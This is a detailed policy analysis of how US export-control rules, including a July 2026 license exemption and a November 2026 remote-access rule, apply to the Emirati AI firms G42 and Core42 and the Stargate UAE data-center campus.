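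Sheikh Tahnoon, the controlling shareholder, is also Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler, and he oversees the sovereign fund ADIA, the investment company ADQ, First Abu Dhabi Bank, International Holding Company and MGX, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026). If he transferred his G42 shares to one of these, the registered shareholder would change, but very little else would. He is also national security adviser, so G42, unlike an ordinary family business, has a chairman who helps direct the security services of the country where it keeps its chips.

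Xiao, the chief executive, would not help G42 count as a US company under any of the four tests. He renounced his US citizenship, according to the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff.

### The reported talks

On 15 July, five days after the rule took effect, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. The article, *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), presented the idea as a sign of growing ties between the UAE and the United States. It mentioned that G42 could buy chips freely for at least nine months, but not that the company was supposed to become American in that time. Selling "some" shares would fall short of the American majority that Emirati officials had reportedly promised.

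Bloomberg published two further reports in early September. According to the first, G42 had begun preliminary talks with potential investors about raising billions of dollars. Jiemian's *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026) reported on 3 September that G42 had not settled the amount or form.

A day later, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* summarizes that report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The options included an American majority shareholder and a new US entity, and G42 had made no final decision. In a response that TNW notes was not a denial, a G42 representative told Bloomberg that the company was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions or potential transactions.

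G42 can apply for an advisory opinion as an Emirati company, so TNW overstates the rule when it repeats Bloomberg's claim that G42 must change its corporate structure to keep buying chips without a license after April. TNW's argument that American ownership "converts a licence into a property right" is also too strong. BIS can remove any of the eight American firms by amending the list, even though their listings have no expiry date.

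The two September reports may describe one deal or two. A company that raises money by issuing shares keeps the cash itself, while in a sale of existing shares the cash goes to the owners. The two routes to an American majority have very different prices. If a company is worth *V* and Americans already own a fraction *a* of it, they reach half by paying:

$$\text{new shares: } V(1-2a) \qquad \text{existing shares: } V\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-a\right)$$

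If Americans owned 10% of a company worth $20 billion, they could reach half by buying $8 billion of existing shares. If they bought new shares instead, they would need $16 billion, because the company would then be worth $36 billion and their part $18 billion. A majority would take slightly more in either case. G42's value is not public, so it's unclear whether "billions" would come close to buying a majority. The money could also be debt, which would give the lenders no ownership.

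A majority buyer would also get businesses unrelated to Emirati chips. G42 recently launched a European and British arm and has announced data centers in France and Italy, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). A new American company could take over only the UAE data centers, which might suit both sides better.

No sale was known as of early December 2026. That left four months to find a buyer, agree on a price, and satisfy both governments.

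### How each structure would fare

The "new vehicle" in Bloomberg's report could be an American subsidiary of G42 or an American parent company that owns it. The table shows whether each change alone would make G42 count as American, and includes a move of headquarters for comparison.

| Structure | Incorporation | Headquarters and ultimate parent | Majority ownership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
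| Americans buy a minority stake | No | No | No, unless total American holdings pass half | Probably not |
| Americans buy a majority stake | No | Partly: one American buyer could become the ultimate parent, but G42's headquarters would still be in Abu Dhabi | Yes | Usually, unless Sheikh Tahnoon keeps a dominant minority or special rights |
| G42 forms a US subsidiary | The subsidiary only | No | No | No |
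| G42's owners put a US parent above it | The parent only | Partly: the parent could have its headquarters in the US | No, if the same people own the parent | No |
| G42 moves its headquarters to the US | No | Yes, if no Emirati parent stands above it | No | No |

No single change passes every test. The safest combination is an American parent company headquartered in the United States, with Americans holding most of its shares and appointing most of its board. Group 42 Holding Ltd would still legally be an Emirati company, but so are the local subsidiaries of American companies that BIS has already approved.

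The US parent with unchanged owners would be the easiest structure to abuse. Startups often do something similar to attract American investors. Their shareholders swap their shares for shares in a new Delaware company, which then owns the old one. G42 could do this quickly, and Sheikh Tahnoon would keep the same power. BIS would have had little reason to give G42 nine months if it wanted only incorporation, so that alone is the least likely of the four tests.

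A test based on control would be the hardest for the Emirati side to accept. TNW notes that an American majority owner would be unusual in a national champion whose chairman is the president's brother. The UAE might prefer to sell most of the shares but keep most of the votes, for example by keeping shares with extra voting rights. This would satisfy an ownership test that counted only shares while leaving the same people in charge.

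Americans could also be put in charge of G42's data centers without a sale. The Defense Department lets some foreign-owned American contractors do classified work under a proxy agreement, in which American citizens with security clearances cast the foreign owner's votes. A similar arrangement for G42's data centers would fail the ownership test.

If G42 handed its servers to a new US subsidiary, that would be an in-country transfer, and G42 would need a license until BIS put the subsidiary on the approved list, even though the subsidiary is American. A sale of shares avoids this requirement because the same company still has and uses the chips.

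A serious buyer would want BIS's view before paying, so the parties could make completing the sale conditional on written confirmation from BIS. G42 could also describe the planned ownership in its request for an advisory opinion, since Latham & Watkins advises applicants to document their organizational structure. BIS could then approve G42 on either ground without defining "U.S. companies".

### Could Core42 qualify without G42?

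Read literally, the preamble requires both companies to become US companies. But Core42 has its own entry on the list, and BIS could renew one entry without the other.

Core42 can hardly pass the ownership or control test on its own while G42 owns and controls it. Its ultimate parent is also Emirati, and opening a US office would not change that. Core42 could incorporate in Delaware by itself, but incorporation is the weakest of the tests.

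G42 could instead sell most of Core42 to an American company. That would be a smaller deal than selling G42, and Sheikh Tahnoon would keep the rest of the group. Core42 already has an American business that a new owner could build on. Core42 took 20 megawatts of capacity as the main tenant of a data center in downtown Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026).

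If Core42 became American and G42 stayed Emirati, Core42 could receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a license and rent computing time on them to G42. This might not be what Washington wanted. G42 would not have to be on the list if an ordinary cloud customer is not an end user, which is the more likely reading. It would lose the right to receive new chips without a license but could still use a great deal of computing power.

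If G42 becomes American and keeps Core42, Core42 would probably qualify too. BIS extended its approval of the eight American firms to their subsidiaries and would have little reason to treat Core42 differently.

### GlobalFoundries: an American headquarters and an Abu Dhabi owner

The headquarters and ownership tests give different results for the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries. Its head office is in Malta, New York, according to Mubadala's *Schedule 13G* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. But Mubadala owned 81.0% of its shares at the end of 2025, according to the annual report quoted in gfs-research's *Mubadala* (2026). GlobalFoundries is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

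Mubadala has since sold shares. GlobalFoundries' *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) reports that Mubadala offered 27.3 million shares in March 2026, which would have left it with about 423 million of 549 million, or 77%. Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026) reports that it sold another $1.8 billion worth in May. At the March price of $42 a share, that would be about 43 million shares, reducing Mubadala's stake to 69%.

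The US government then agreed in October to take a further 4% of the company, according to *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Even if all of that came from Mubadala's shares, the fund would still have about 65%. Its exact stake in December is uncertain, but it would have lost its majority only if it had made other very large sales.

GlobalFoundries is "U.S.-headquartered" in the ordinary sense, but Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns most of it. It would fail BIS's stricter version of the headquarters test if Mubadala counts as its ultimate parent. The American government is nevertheless willing to be a shareholder. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Congress that Emirati investment in GlobalFoundries benefits American technology, according to Al Bayan's article on Cerebras.

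That precedent would help G42 argue for a headquarters test, but the two companies present different risks. American authorities can inspect GlobalFoundries' factories in New York and Vermont, even though its owner is abroad. If Americans bought G42, its chips would still be in Abu Dhabi. The location of the chips and the people with access to them matter more for preventing diversion than the owners' nationality.

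### What each test would do for security

Only the control test directly concerns who could decide how the chips are used. Americans who controlled G42 could choose its customers, appoint its security staff and dismiss an executive who ignored the export rules. Incorporating in the United States would not give them these powers. Moving the headquarters would bring senior managers to the United States but leave the engineers and guards in Abu Dhabi. Majority American ownership would help if one company bought the shares and used its votes, but if the shares were split among many passive funds, those funds would probably never ask who was using a particular server.

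Just Security expects American ownership to give the US government greater oversight of G42. That is plausible, but most of it would be indirect, through shareholders, who can inspect and direct a company in ways that officials cannot. An American owner with its own export business would also have a lot to lose if G42 broke the rules.

A foreign company that passes on controlled chips without a required license breaks US law, so American prosecutors could already charge G42 for doing so. Reaching the people, money and records involved is harder. An American company with assets in the United States is easier to fine, and its managers are easier to arrest if they live there.

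If G42 became a Delaware company, it and its foreign branches would also come under BIS limits on what U.S. persons may do to support weapons programs and foreign military intelligence. These limits apply even when no American technology is involved. They would not automatically cover an Emirati subsidiary of a new American parent, but the parent itself could not help with the restricted work. Xiao would be covered while in the United States, because the definition of a U.S. person includes anyone physically there. Moving the headquarters to the United States could therefore bring him under the limits, but a sale of shares would not.

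Becoming a US company could make G42 less appealing to governments. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, American technology companies must hand over customer information subpoenaed in a criminal investigation, even if they keep it abroad. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the UAE saw such laws as a threat to its control over its own data, and that they were one reason G42 began to build secure systems. An American parent company could receive such demands for data in Abu Dhabi if it controlled that data. G42's American operations may already expose it to some of these demands.

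Under all four tests, the land, buildings and local staff would stay under Emirati law. The UAE could order a data center to admit Emirati officials, or stop an American owner from taking the chips out of the country. American inspectors would still need Emirati cooperation to enter. The same is true of Microsoft's data centers in the UAE, and BIS gave Microsoft license-free access with no expiry date. BIS therefore seems willing to accept the risks of Emirati jurisdiction when an American company runs the site.

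The kind of monitoring G42 plans with its common operating picture would address misuse more directly than a change of owner would. It could work under an Emirati or American owner, and it would still be needed after a change of owner because ownership records don't show who is using the chips. BIS could make the monitoring a condition of accepting G42 as a US company.

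## How the November 2026 remote-access rule affects the window

Since 19 November 2026, G42 and Core42 have needed a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even on chips they received without a license. The requirement, section 744.24 of the EAR, is part of an interim final rule that took effect on publication. The same rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement that BIS had relied on in July to keep the strongest chips under license in the UAE. It is therefore unclear whether chips sent to the UAE are still subject to a license requirement from which G42 and Core42 need an exemption.

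### Do the strongest chips still need a license for the UAE?

They probably do, but BIS did not confirm this in its summary of the rule. In July, BIS named the UAE only in paragraph (B), which covers the weaker chips. For the stronger chips, it relied on the worldwide requirement in paragraph (A).

The November rule removed the worldwide requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, it restored the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The UAE left D:4 in July and is not one of the five added countries. The requirement for the strongest chips therefore still applies to the UAE only if the amended paragraph (A) covers it another way, for instance by name. If it doesn't, BIS can't rely on its July announcement, because an agency can't enforce a requirement it has deleted.

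The possible outcomes for the strongest chips are very different:

| Effect of the November rule | G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 | G42 and Core42 afterward, without renewal | Unlisted Emirati companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the UAE requirement and Supplement No. 8 | No license | License | License |
| It drops the UAE requirement | No license | No license | No license |
| It keeps the requirement but drops Supplement No. 8 | License | License | License |

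The first outcome is the most likely. BIS described the five-country requirement as coming "in addition to the current license requirements for advanced semiconductors", which suggests it meant to keep the existing ones. The Federal Register text lists keeping the UAE requirement as one of the July rule's three aims. If BIS had dropped it, any company in Dubai could buy the strongest chips freely but would still need a license for weaker ones. That would be strange for a rule meant to tighten controls, and neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions dropping the requirement.

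The November rule's effect on the July policy may still be accidental. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and their drafters may not have noticed that the July policy depended on a provision they were deleting. If so, the Commerce Secretary could fix the mistake fairly quickly, because the new rule lets the Secretary designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

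The third outcome has the least support. BIS has not announced that it is withdrawing anyone's approval, and the paragraph that Supplement No. 8 refers to still exists, because BIS put the five new countries in a subparagraph of it.

G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a country-based license until April under either of the first two outcomes. The difference between these outcomes would matter to them on 6 April, because under the second the expiry would affect only weaker chips that they have little reason to buy. The difference already matters to unlisted Emirati companies, so anyone selling to one should check the amended paragraph (A) and, if in doubt, assume that the sale needs a license.

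Chinese-headquartered buyers in the UAE have no such window, because BIS said in the November rule that the older requirement for chips going to them is still in effect.

The rescission also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced this control, but it had remained in the regulations as a possible obstacle to Microsoft's plan to supply G42 with model weights.

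### A clue to what "U.S. companies" means

The license requirement for the five new countries excludes American companies, subject to reporting. According to BIS, a company qualifies if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS already used the same headquarters test to identify Chinese companies.

A company passes the test if either it or its parent is headquartered in the United States, which is easier than if both had to be. Read literally, the test would cover a company headquartered in New York with an Emirati parent, and an Abu Dhabi company with an American parent, whoever owned the parent's shares. If BIS applied the same test to G42, G42's owners could put a US-headquartered company above it and keep their shares, which is the structure most open to abuse.

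The July rule does not adopt this definition, and people from other parts of the government drafted the November rule. The exclusion is still useful to G42's lawyers as the most recent example of how a BIS regulation separates American companies from others. It also matters in practice because an Emirati G42 would need a license for chips at a data center in Malaysia, while an American G42 might only have to make sure its supplier filed the reports.

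### How section 744.24 works

Section 744.24 regulates the movement of chips, and changes in their use, when they will serve certain remote customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) misdescribes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The rule applies wherever the data center is located, so one in Abu Dhabi is covered if it serves enough computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. The summary that appears above Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) wrongly places the affected data centers in those countries.

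The control applies to the advanced computing items that G42 and Core42 may receive license-free, along with related software and technology. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers them needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

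As under General Prohibition 10, awareness of a high probability is enough, so a server maker can't protect itself by never asking who Core42's customers are. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centers to conduct "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers. The license test is narrower because it depends on headquarters, not shareholdings, but tracing a Chinese shareholder may reveal a Chinese ultimate parent.

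The rule covers indirect access. If Core42 rents a cluster to a company in Singapore that resells the time to an AI laboratory in Shanghai, the laboratory's use counts as access under the rule. Core42 could not determine whether it needed a license from its contract with the Singaporean company alone.

Two further provisions close obvious ways around the control:

- **Later changes of use.** A data center may buy chips for permitted customers and start serving Chinese ones a year later. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original sale.
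- **No *de minimis* exemption.** A foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content, often up to 25% of its value, is normally outside the EAR. Morrison Foerster reports that companies can't use that allowance here if they know of a prohibited use. Building an American chip into an expensive foreign machine therefore does not free the machine from the control.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. It considers them less of a threat to national security than the large AI models that the control is meant to restrict.

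### The threshold in chips

Computing power is "significant" when the access exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the score that BIS also uses to classify individual chips. An Nvidia H100 has the same TPP as an H200, 15,832. The number of H100s at the threshold is:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

A data center could offer Chinese companies at most 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. The number is much lower for current chips. Nvidia rates the processor in its GB300 systems at 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, so 200 of them reach the 12,000,000 threshold exactly. Nvidia sells these processors in racks of 72, so two full racks are below the threshold and three are above it.

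Two hundred processors are very few for G42, less than 0.6% of its 2025 allowance of 35,000 GB300s if each GB300 counts as one processor.

A Chinese company can still do serious work with 757 H100s, because TPP measures how fast chips calculate, not how much calculation a customer does over time. Renting them for a year gives the same score as renting them for a day. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which match H100s in 8-bit speed. The same work would take about five months on 757 H100s. V3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, but it is still capable.

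The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If Core42 served Chinese customers with 400 H100s at each of two separate Emirati sites, each site would score about 6.3 million. If it linked the sites in this way, their combined score would be 12.7 million and Core42 would need a license.

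It is less clear how to count several customers. BIS's introduction to the rule mentions access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering computing power for "companies". Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if counted together. Since the score is an "aggregate", a cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for public comments.

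### Core42 and a Chinese customer

Suppose a Shanghai AI laboratory wants to rent five GB300 racks from Core42 in Abu Dhabi to train a language model. The racks hold 360 processors with a combined TPP of 21.6 million. Core42 would keep the hardware, so under the July rule alone the laboratory would probably not be an end user, and Core42's suppliers would have no clear duty to get a license.

Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, if Core42 buys racks for a customer covered by the rule and its supplier knows that, the supplier now needs a license before shipping them. If Core42 already has the racks when it signs the contract, Core42 needs the license itself.

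Core42's listing in Supplement No. 8 does not help in either case, because it removes only the license requirement based on the chips' destination. Section 744.24 is an end-use control in Part 744, which BIS expressly left in force for approved recipients. BIS's summary of the new section describes no exemption for trusted companies. Moving its headquarters to the United States would not help Core42 either, because BIS described the exclusion for US-headquartered companies as part of the five-country requirement.

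If the laboratory instead rented two racks and Core42 served no other Chinese customers, the score would be 8.6 million and section 744.24 would not require a license. BIS's May 2025 warning about training models for weapons or military intelligence would still apply. If the customer were a Chinese online retailer that used all five racks to recommend shoes, the exemption for recommender systems would apply. If the retailer also used them to train a general-purpose chatbot, Core42 could not safely apply the exemption to that work.

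BIS could still license the original deal, because it promised to review applications case by case and did not announce a presumption of denial. But G42 would be asking the US government to let it train a Chinese company's models while it was trying to convince that government that it had cut its ties with China.

### The February deadline for existing services

Some data centers were already providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold before 19 November. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

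The rule requires an operator to have the license by that date, not just to have applied for it. The ordinary limit for decisions is 90 days, so only an operator whose application was registered on the first day could count on an answer by 17 February. For an application registered on 5 December, the ordinary limit runs to 5 March. An operator still waiting in February would have to cut its Chinese customers down to the threshold, stop serving them, or risk the restrictions.

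BIS did not specify what the restrictions would be. The simplest restriction on G42 and Core42 would be to let their permission expire on 6 April, 48 days after the February deadline. BIS could also remove them from the list earlier. Neither company is publicly known to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. If either does, it would have to resolve this while asking BIS to renew its approval.

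The rule has a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way on 19 November. AIAIAI.FYI gives 21 December as the last day for them to arrive.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (The administration now officially uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

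The Commerce Secretary decides who joins or stays on Supplement No. 8, and must consult the national security adviser but not the Treasury. But the November rule shows that officials outside Commerce can take over chip policy when the White House wants them to, so G42 can't assume that good relations with BIS will be enough in April.

The timing also reflects pressure over Nvidia's dealings with China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) presents the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster cites worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense congressional oversight.

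The early commercial effects appear large. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which gives no figure for the UAE. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese labs may train their models in China and run them abroad. BIS meant the control to cover both training and running advanced models, but running a model is easier to split among small, unconnected clusters that are each below the threshold.

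Cloud companies have until 19 January 2027 to submit comments asking for a higher threshold or a clearer way of counting customers, but BIS does not have to answer them before the February deadline.

### How far the rule answers the July critics

Section 744.24 greatly weakens the critics' complaint that the July rule left Chinese companies free to rent chips in Abu Dhabi. It restores a limit for chips that arrive without a license, and it also covers chips that G42 received earlier. The limit applies to resellers and to later changes of customer.

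The complaint is still partly valid for rentals below the threshold. A Chinese company could rent just under 12,000,000 TPP from Core42 and the same amount from each of several unrelated providers without any single data center exceeding the threshold. Whether BIS could treat this as evasion would depend on what each provider knew.

Enforcement is the larger weakness. An inspector can count the racks in a building but needs contracts, ownership records and usage logs to learn who is using the chips. BIS has few officials overseas to review these records. G42's planned system for tracking the user of every regulated chip could provide much of this evidence if American officials could check it independently.

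Washington also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new chip license requirements or a lower status under the export rules, and that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List. The UAE has more to lose than it did before July because it is now in Country Group A:5. But the threat's credibility depends on Washington's willingness to punish an ally it rewarded only months earlier.

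## What a lapse on 6 April 2027 would stop

If BIS lets the permission expire, suppliers will need a license for almost every advanced chip they send to G42 or Core42 in the UAE. This assumes that the November 2026 rule kept the UAE license requirement for the strongest chips, as it probably did. The two firms will keep the chips they already have, and the listed American companies can keep importing chips for their own Emirati data centers. The harm from a lapse therefore depends largely on who takes delivery of the servers at one construction site near Abu Dhabi.

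### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is a planned group of data centers with a total capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 leads the consortium building it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

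The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. It is not publicly known who will own the servers or how much of the cluster each customer will rent. If Oracle buys the servers and runs them for OpenAI, a lapse would not affect the purchase, because both companies are on BIS's approved list with no expiry date. If G42 buys the servers and leases them to OpenAI, the suppliers would need licenses after a lapse.

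G42 seems to want to do more than rent out data centers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would open before the end of the year. On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the 200 megawatts as due. By early December, no one had announced that any of it was running.

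The war with Iran has changed the plans for the other 4 gigawatts. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, the UAE will probably spread the later phases over several sites and may build some underground. The first phase is going ahead with extra protection against air attack. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

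### How many chips the campus would hold

In 2025 the electrical equipment company Schneider Electric published a data center design that allows up to 142 kilowatts for each rack of 72 GB300 processors. If all the power went to the racks, the number of processors would be:

$$N = 72 \times \frac{\text{power in kilowatts}}{142}$$

This gives about 101,000 processors for 200 megawatts and 507,000 for 1 gigawatt. Those are upper limits if the campus figures include power for cooling, storage and other equipment. Just Security's estimate of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts allows for that equipment, since the processor racks would draw about 69 megawatts and leave 31 for everything else.

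| Capacity | Processors, racks only | Processors, Just Security's ratio | Racks at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts | 101,000 | 70,000 | 972 |
| 1 gigawatt | 507,000 | 350,000 | 4,861 |

Prices also support the lower estimate. A GB300 rack costs about $4 million (Saleem, 2026, *SpaceX Awards Foxconn A Part In A Huge $52 Billion Order*). At that price, 350,000 processors would cost $19 billion and 507,000 would cost $28 billion. If the $30 billion for Stargate UAE includes the chips, the higher estimate would leave only about $2 billion for buildings and power equipment.

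The 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department authorized in November 2025 would provide either 35,000 or 70,000 AI processors, depending on what "GB300" means. In Nvidia's terminology, a GB300 "superchip" is a module with two AI processors and one general-purpose processor. But buyers and journalists usually count individual AI processors, and Just Security describes the authorization as covering 35,000 "processors". The lower figure is therefore more likely, although Commerce's wording does not settle it.

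At Just Security's ratio, 35,000 processors would fill half of the first 200 megawatts and a tenth of the full gigawatt. If Commerce was counting modules, the authorized chips would fill all of the first 200 megawatts and a fifth of the gigawatt. Either way, most of Stargate UAE's chips would need some other permission.

These estimates are all for one generation of hardware. Nvidia has begun to deliver its successor, Vera Rubin, so G42 may buy fewer, more powerful processors for the later phases.

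### Orders and deliveries since July

Before the July rule, only a first batch of chips, of unknown size, had arrived under the 2025 authorization. By early December 2026, neither G42 nor Core42 had publicly reported an order or a delivery under the rule. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has shipped, because neither company has to publish its purchases and the rule does not require them to report deliveries.

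Delivery times for GB300 racks in Abu Dhabi aren't public either. The only indication is the roughly six months between the November 2025 authorization and the first confirmed delivery. At that pace, G42 would have had to order by early October 2026 to receive chips before the permission expires, and an order placed in early December would arrive in June 2027. A new order could arrive faster, because those six months probably included talks about the security conditions on the earlier chips.

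Nvidia's suppliers can build enough racks. Saleem describes a SpaceX order for 13,000 GB300 racks, more than 13 times what the first 200 megawatts would hold. But orders that large mean G42 has to compete for its place in the queue.

Construction may limit G42 more than the supply of chips does. Just Security reports that connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months on average before the war. Counting from the groundbreaking in May 2025, that would be March 2027, a few weeks before the permission expires. A flagship project could beat the average, and Just Security says satellite images suggest work has continued, but the war has almost certainly slowed it. Most of the gigawatt will probably still be without chips in April 2027, whatever BIS decides.

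### What would need a license after the deadline

The table assumes that BIS has given no notice by 6 April and that there is no forbidden end use.

| Transaction after a lapse | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A server maker ships new GB300 racks to G42 or Core42 in the UAE | Yes |
| Microsoft gives servers in Dubai to Core42 | Yes |
| Oracle receives racks that it will share with G42 as an end user | Yes |
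| G42 keeps using chips it received lawfully before the deadline | No |
| Oracle receives racks for itself and OpenAI | No |
| An Emirati ministry receives chips for its own computer center | No |
| G42 sells license-free chips to Oracle in the UAE | No |

The third row could surprise companies, because adding G42 as an end user would bring back the license requirement for Oracle's whole shipment. The last row helps G42, because an in-country transfer to a listed American company would still be license-free, so G42 could sell its hardware if it had to. Chips that came under the 2025 authorization might be harder to sell, because their license conditions could restrict it.

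The unused part of the 2025 authorization could survive a lapse. BIS licenses normally last four years, and nothing in the Federal Register text revokes earlier licenses. If G42's suppliers have valid licenses, they could keep shipping until they reach the licensed quantity. G42 therefore has a reason to import as much as possible license-free before 6 April and save its licensed quantity for afterward.

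**Shipments in transit.** The July rule has no provision for chips that are on their way when the permission expires. Suppose a shipment leaves Taiwan on 5 April and reaches Abu Dhabi on 7 April. The Code of Federal Regulations describes the permission as one to "receive" items, and G42 would receive these too late. The seller could still argue that the reexport took place when the goods left Taiwan, while the permission was in force. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule has a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way, and BIS could include something similar in a notice about G42. Without such an allowance, sellers should plan for the chips to arrive before the deadline.

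Parts in a large cluster fail all the time, so G42 would need replacements even if it never bought another rack. The July rule doesn't mention replacement parts, but an older license exception, Servicing and Replacement of Parts and Equipment (RPL), allows one-for-one replacement of broken parts in equipment that the owner received lawfully. It also allows a supplier to repair a part abroad and send it back. BIS left RPL available for advanced chips when it first controlled them in 2022, but a supplier would have to confirm that it still applies after the November rule.

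RPL would not let G42 upgrade its machines, and it generally doesn't cover spare parts stored for future failures, so G42 would have good reason to import a stock of spares before April. The license-free permission also covers some software and technical information for the chips, which would need a license again after a lapse. Another exception allows corrections to software the customer already has, so ordinary bug fixes should not be a problem.

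Whether or not the permission lapses, BIS's November rule requires a license if G42 starts serving Chinese companies above the computing threshold with chips it already has.

### Three outcomes for the campus

Renewal would be the best result for G42 because it could buy chips as each building became ready. OpenAI and Oracle would gain some flexibility because they could share clusters with G42 without a license. Nvidia would have less paperwork but might not sell more chips in total while demand exceeds production.

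Other buyers waiting for the same chips, including American data centers, would lose out, as would G42's competitors in the UAE. One competitor, Abu Dhabi's Aleria, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Some of those chips may be for the new American data center in Aleria's expansion. Any that go to Aleria in the UAE should need a license, because Aleria was not on the approved list in August. The US government would also lose the leverage of a deadline, unless BIS set a new one.

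**A lapse with ordinary licensing** would let BIS apply that pressure again by attaching conditions to each license, and would again give the Defense Department a formal say. G42 would lose time and certainty. The 2025 authorization came six months after the two governments announced their agreement, and if BIS kept to that size, G42 would need nine more to fill the gigawatt with its own chips. BIS could approve larger quantities at once, but lenders might hesitate to finance buildings for chips that still needed approval. G42 would also have to pay for a finished building while it waited for approval.

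**A shift to US companies** would need no decision from BIS. Oracle, Microsoft or OpenAI would take delivery of the servers, and G42 would provide the land, buildings and power. G42 could then rent computing time. Renting probably would not make it an end user, although exclusive control of a whole cluster might. The US companies would gain control of the servers and most of the revenue from them. The servers would still be in the UAE, but G42 could no longer decide who used them.

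The American companies might not want to take over so much of the project, because they would have to buy up to $19 billion of servers and put them within range of Iranian missiles. Just Security modeled the cost of the war by assuming that it would delay construction by six months, raise construction costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and require annual war insurance of 0.5% of the capital invested. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn a lower return than one in the United States. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the attacks.

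If BIS does not renew, a mixture of the last two outcomes is more likely than either alone. American companies would import the chips they need, and G42 would apply for licenses for the rest. According to press reports in 2025, G42 would get a fifth of the chips that the UAE could buy. If it gets the same share of Stargate UAE, it needs about 70,000 processors, and the 2025 authorization already covers half of them. A lapse would put the other 35,000 back under license. If G42 had to buy every chip in the cluster, 315,000 would need licenses. The size of the disruption therefore depends more on who owns the servers than on anything else about the campus, and the partners have not made that public.

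### Would the deadline encourage stockpiling?

A fixed end date gives G42 a reason to import chips before it can use them, because the permission doesn't cover chips that arrive after that date, even if G42 ordered them earlier. The main cost of importing early is the value chips lose while they sit in a warehouse. For example, a $4 million rack with a useful life of five years would lose about $800,000 in each idle year.

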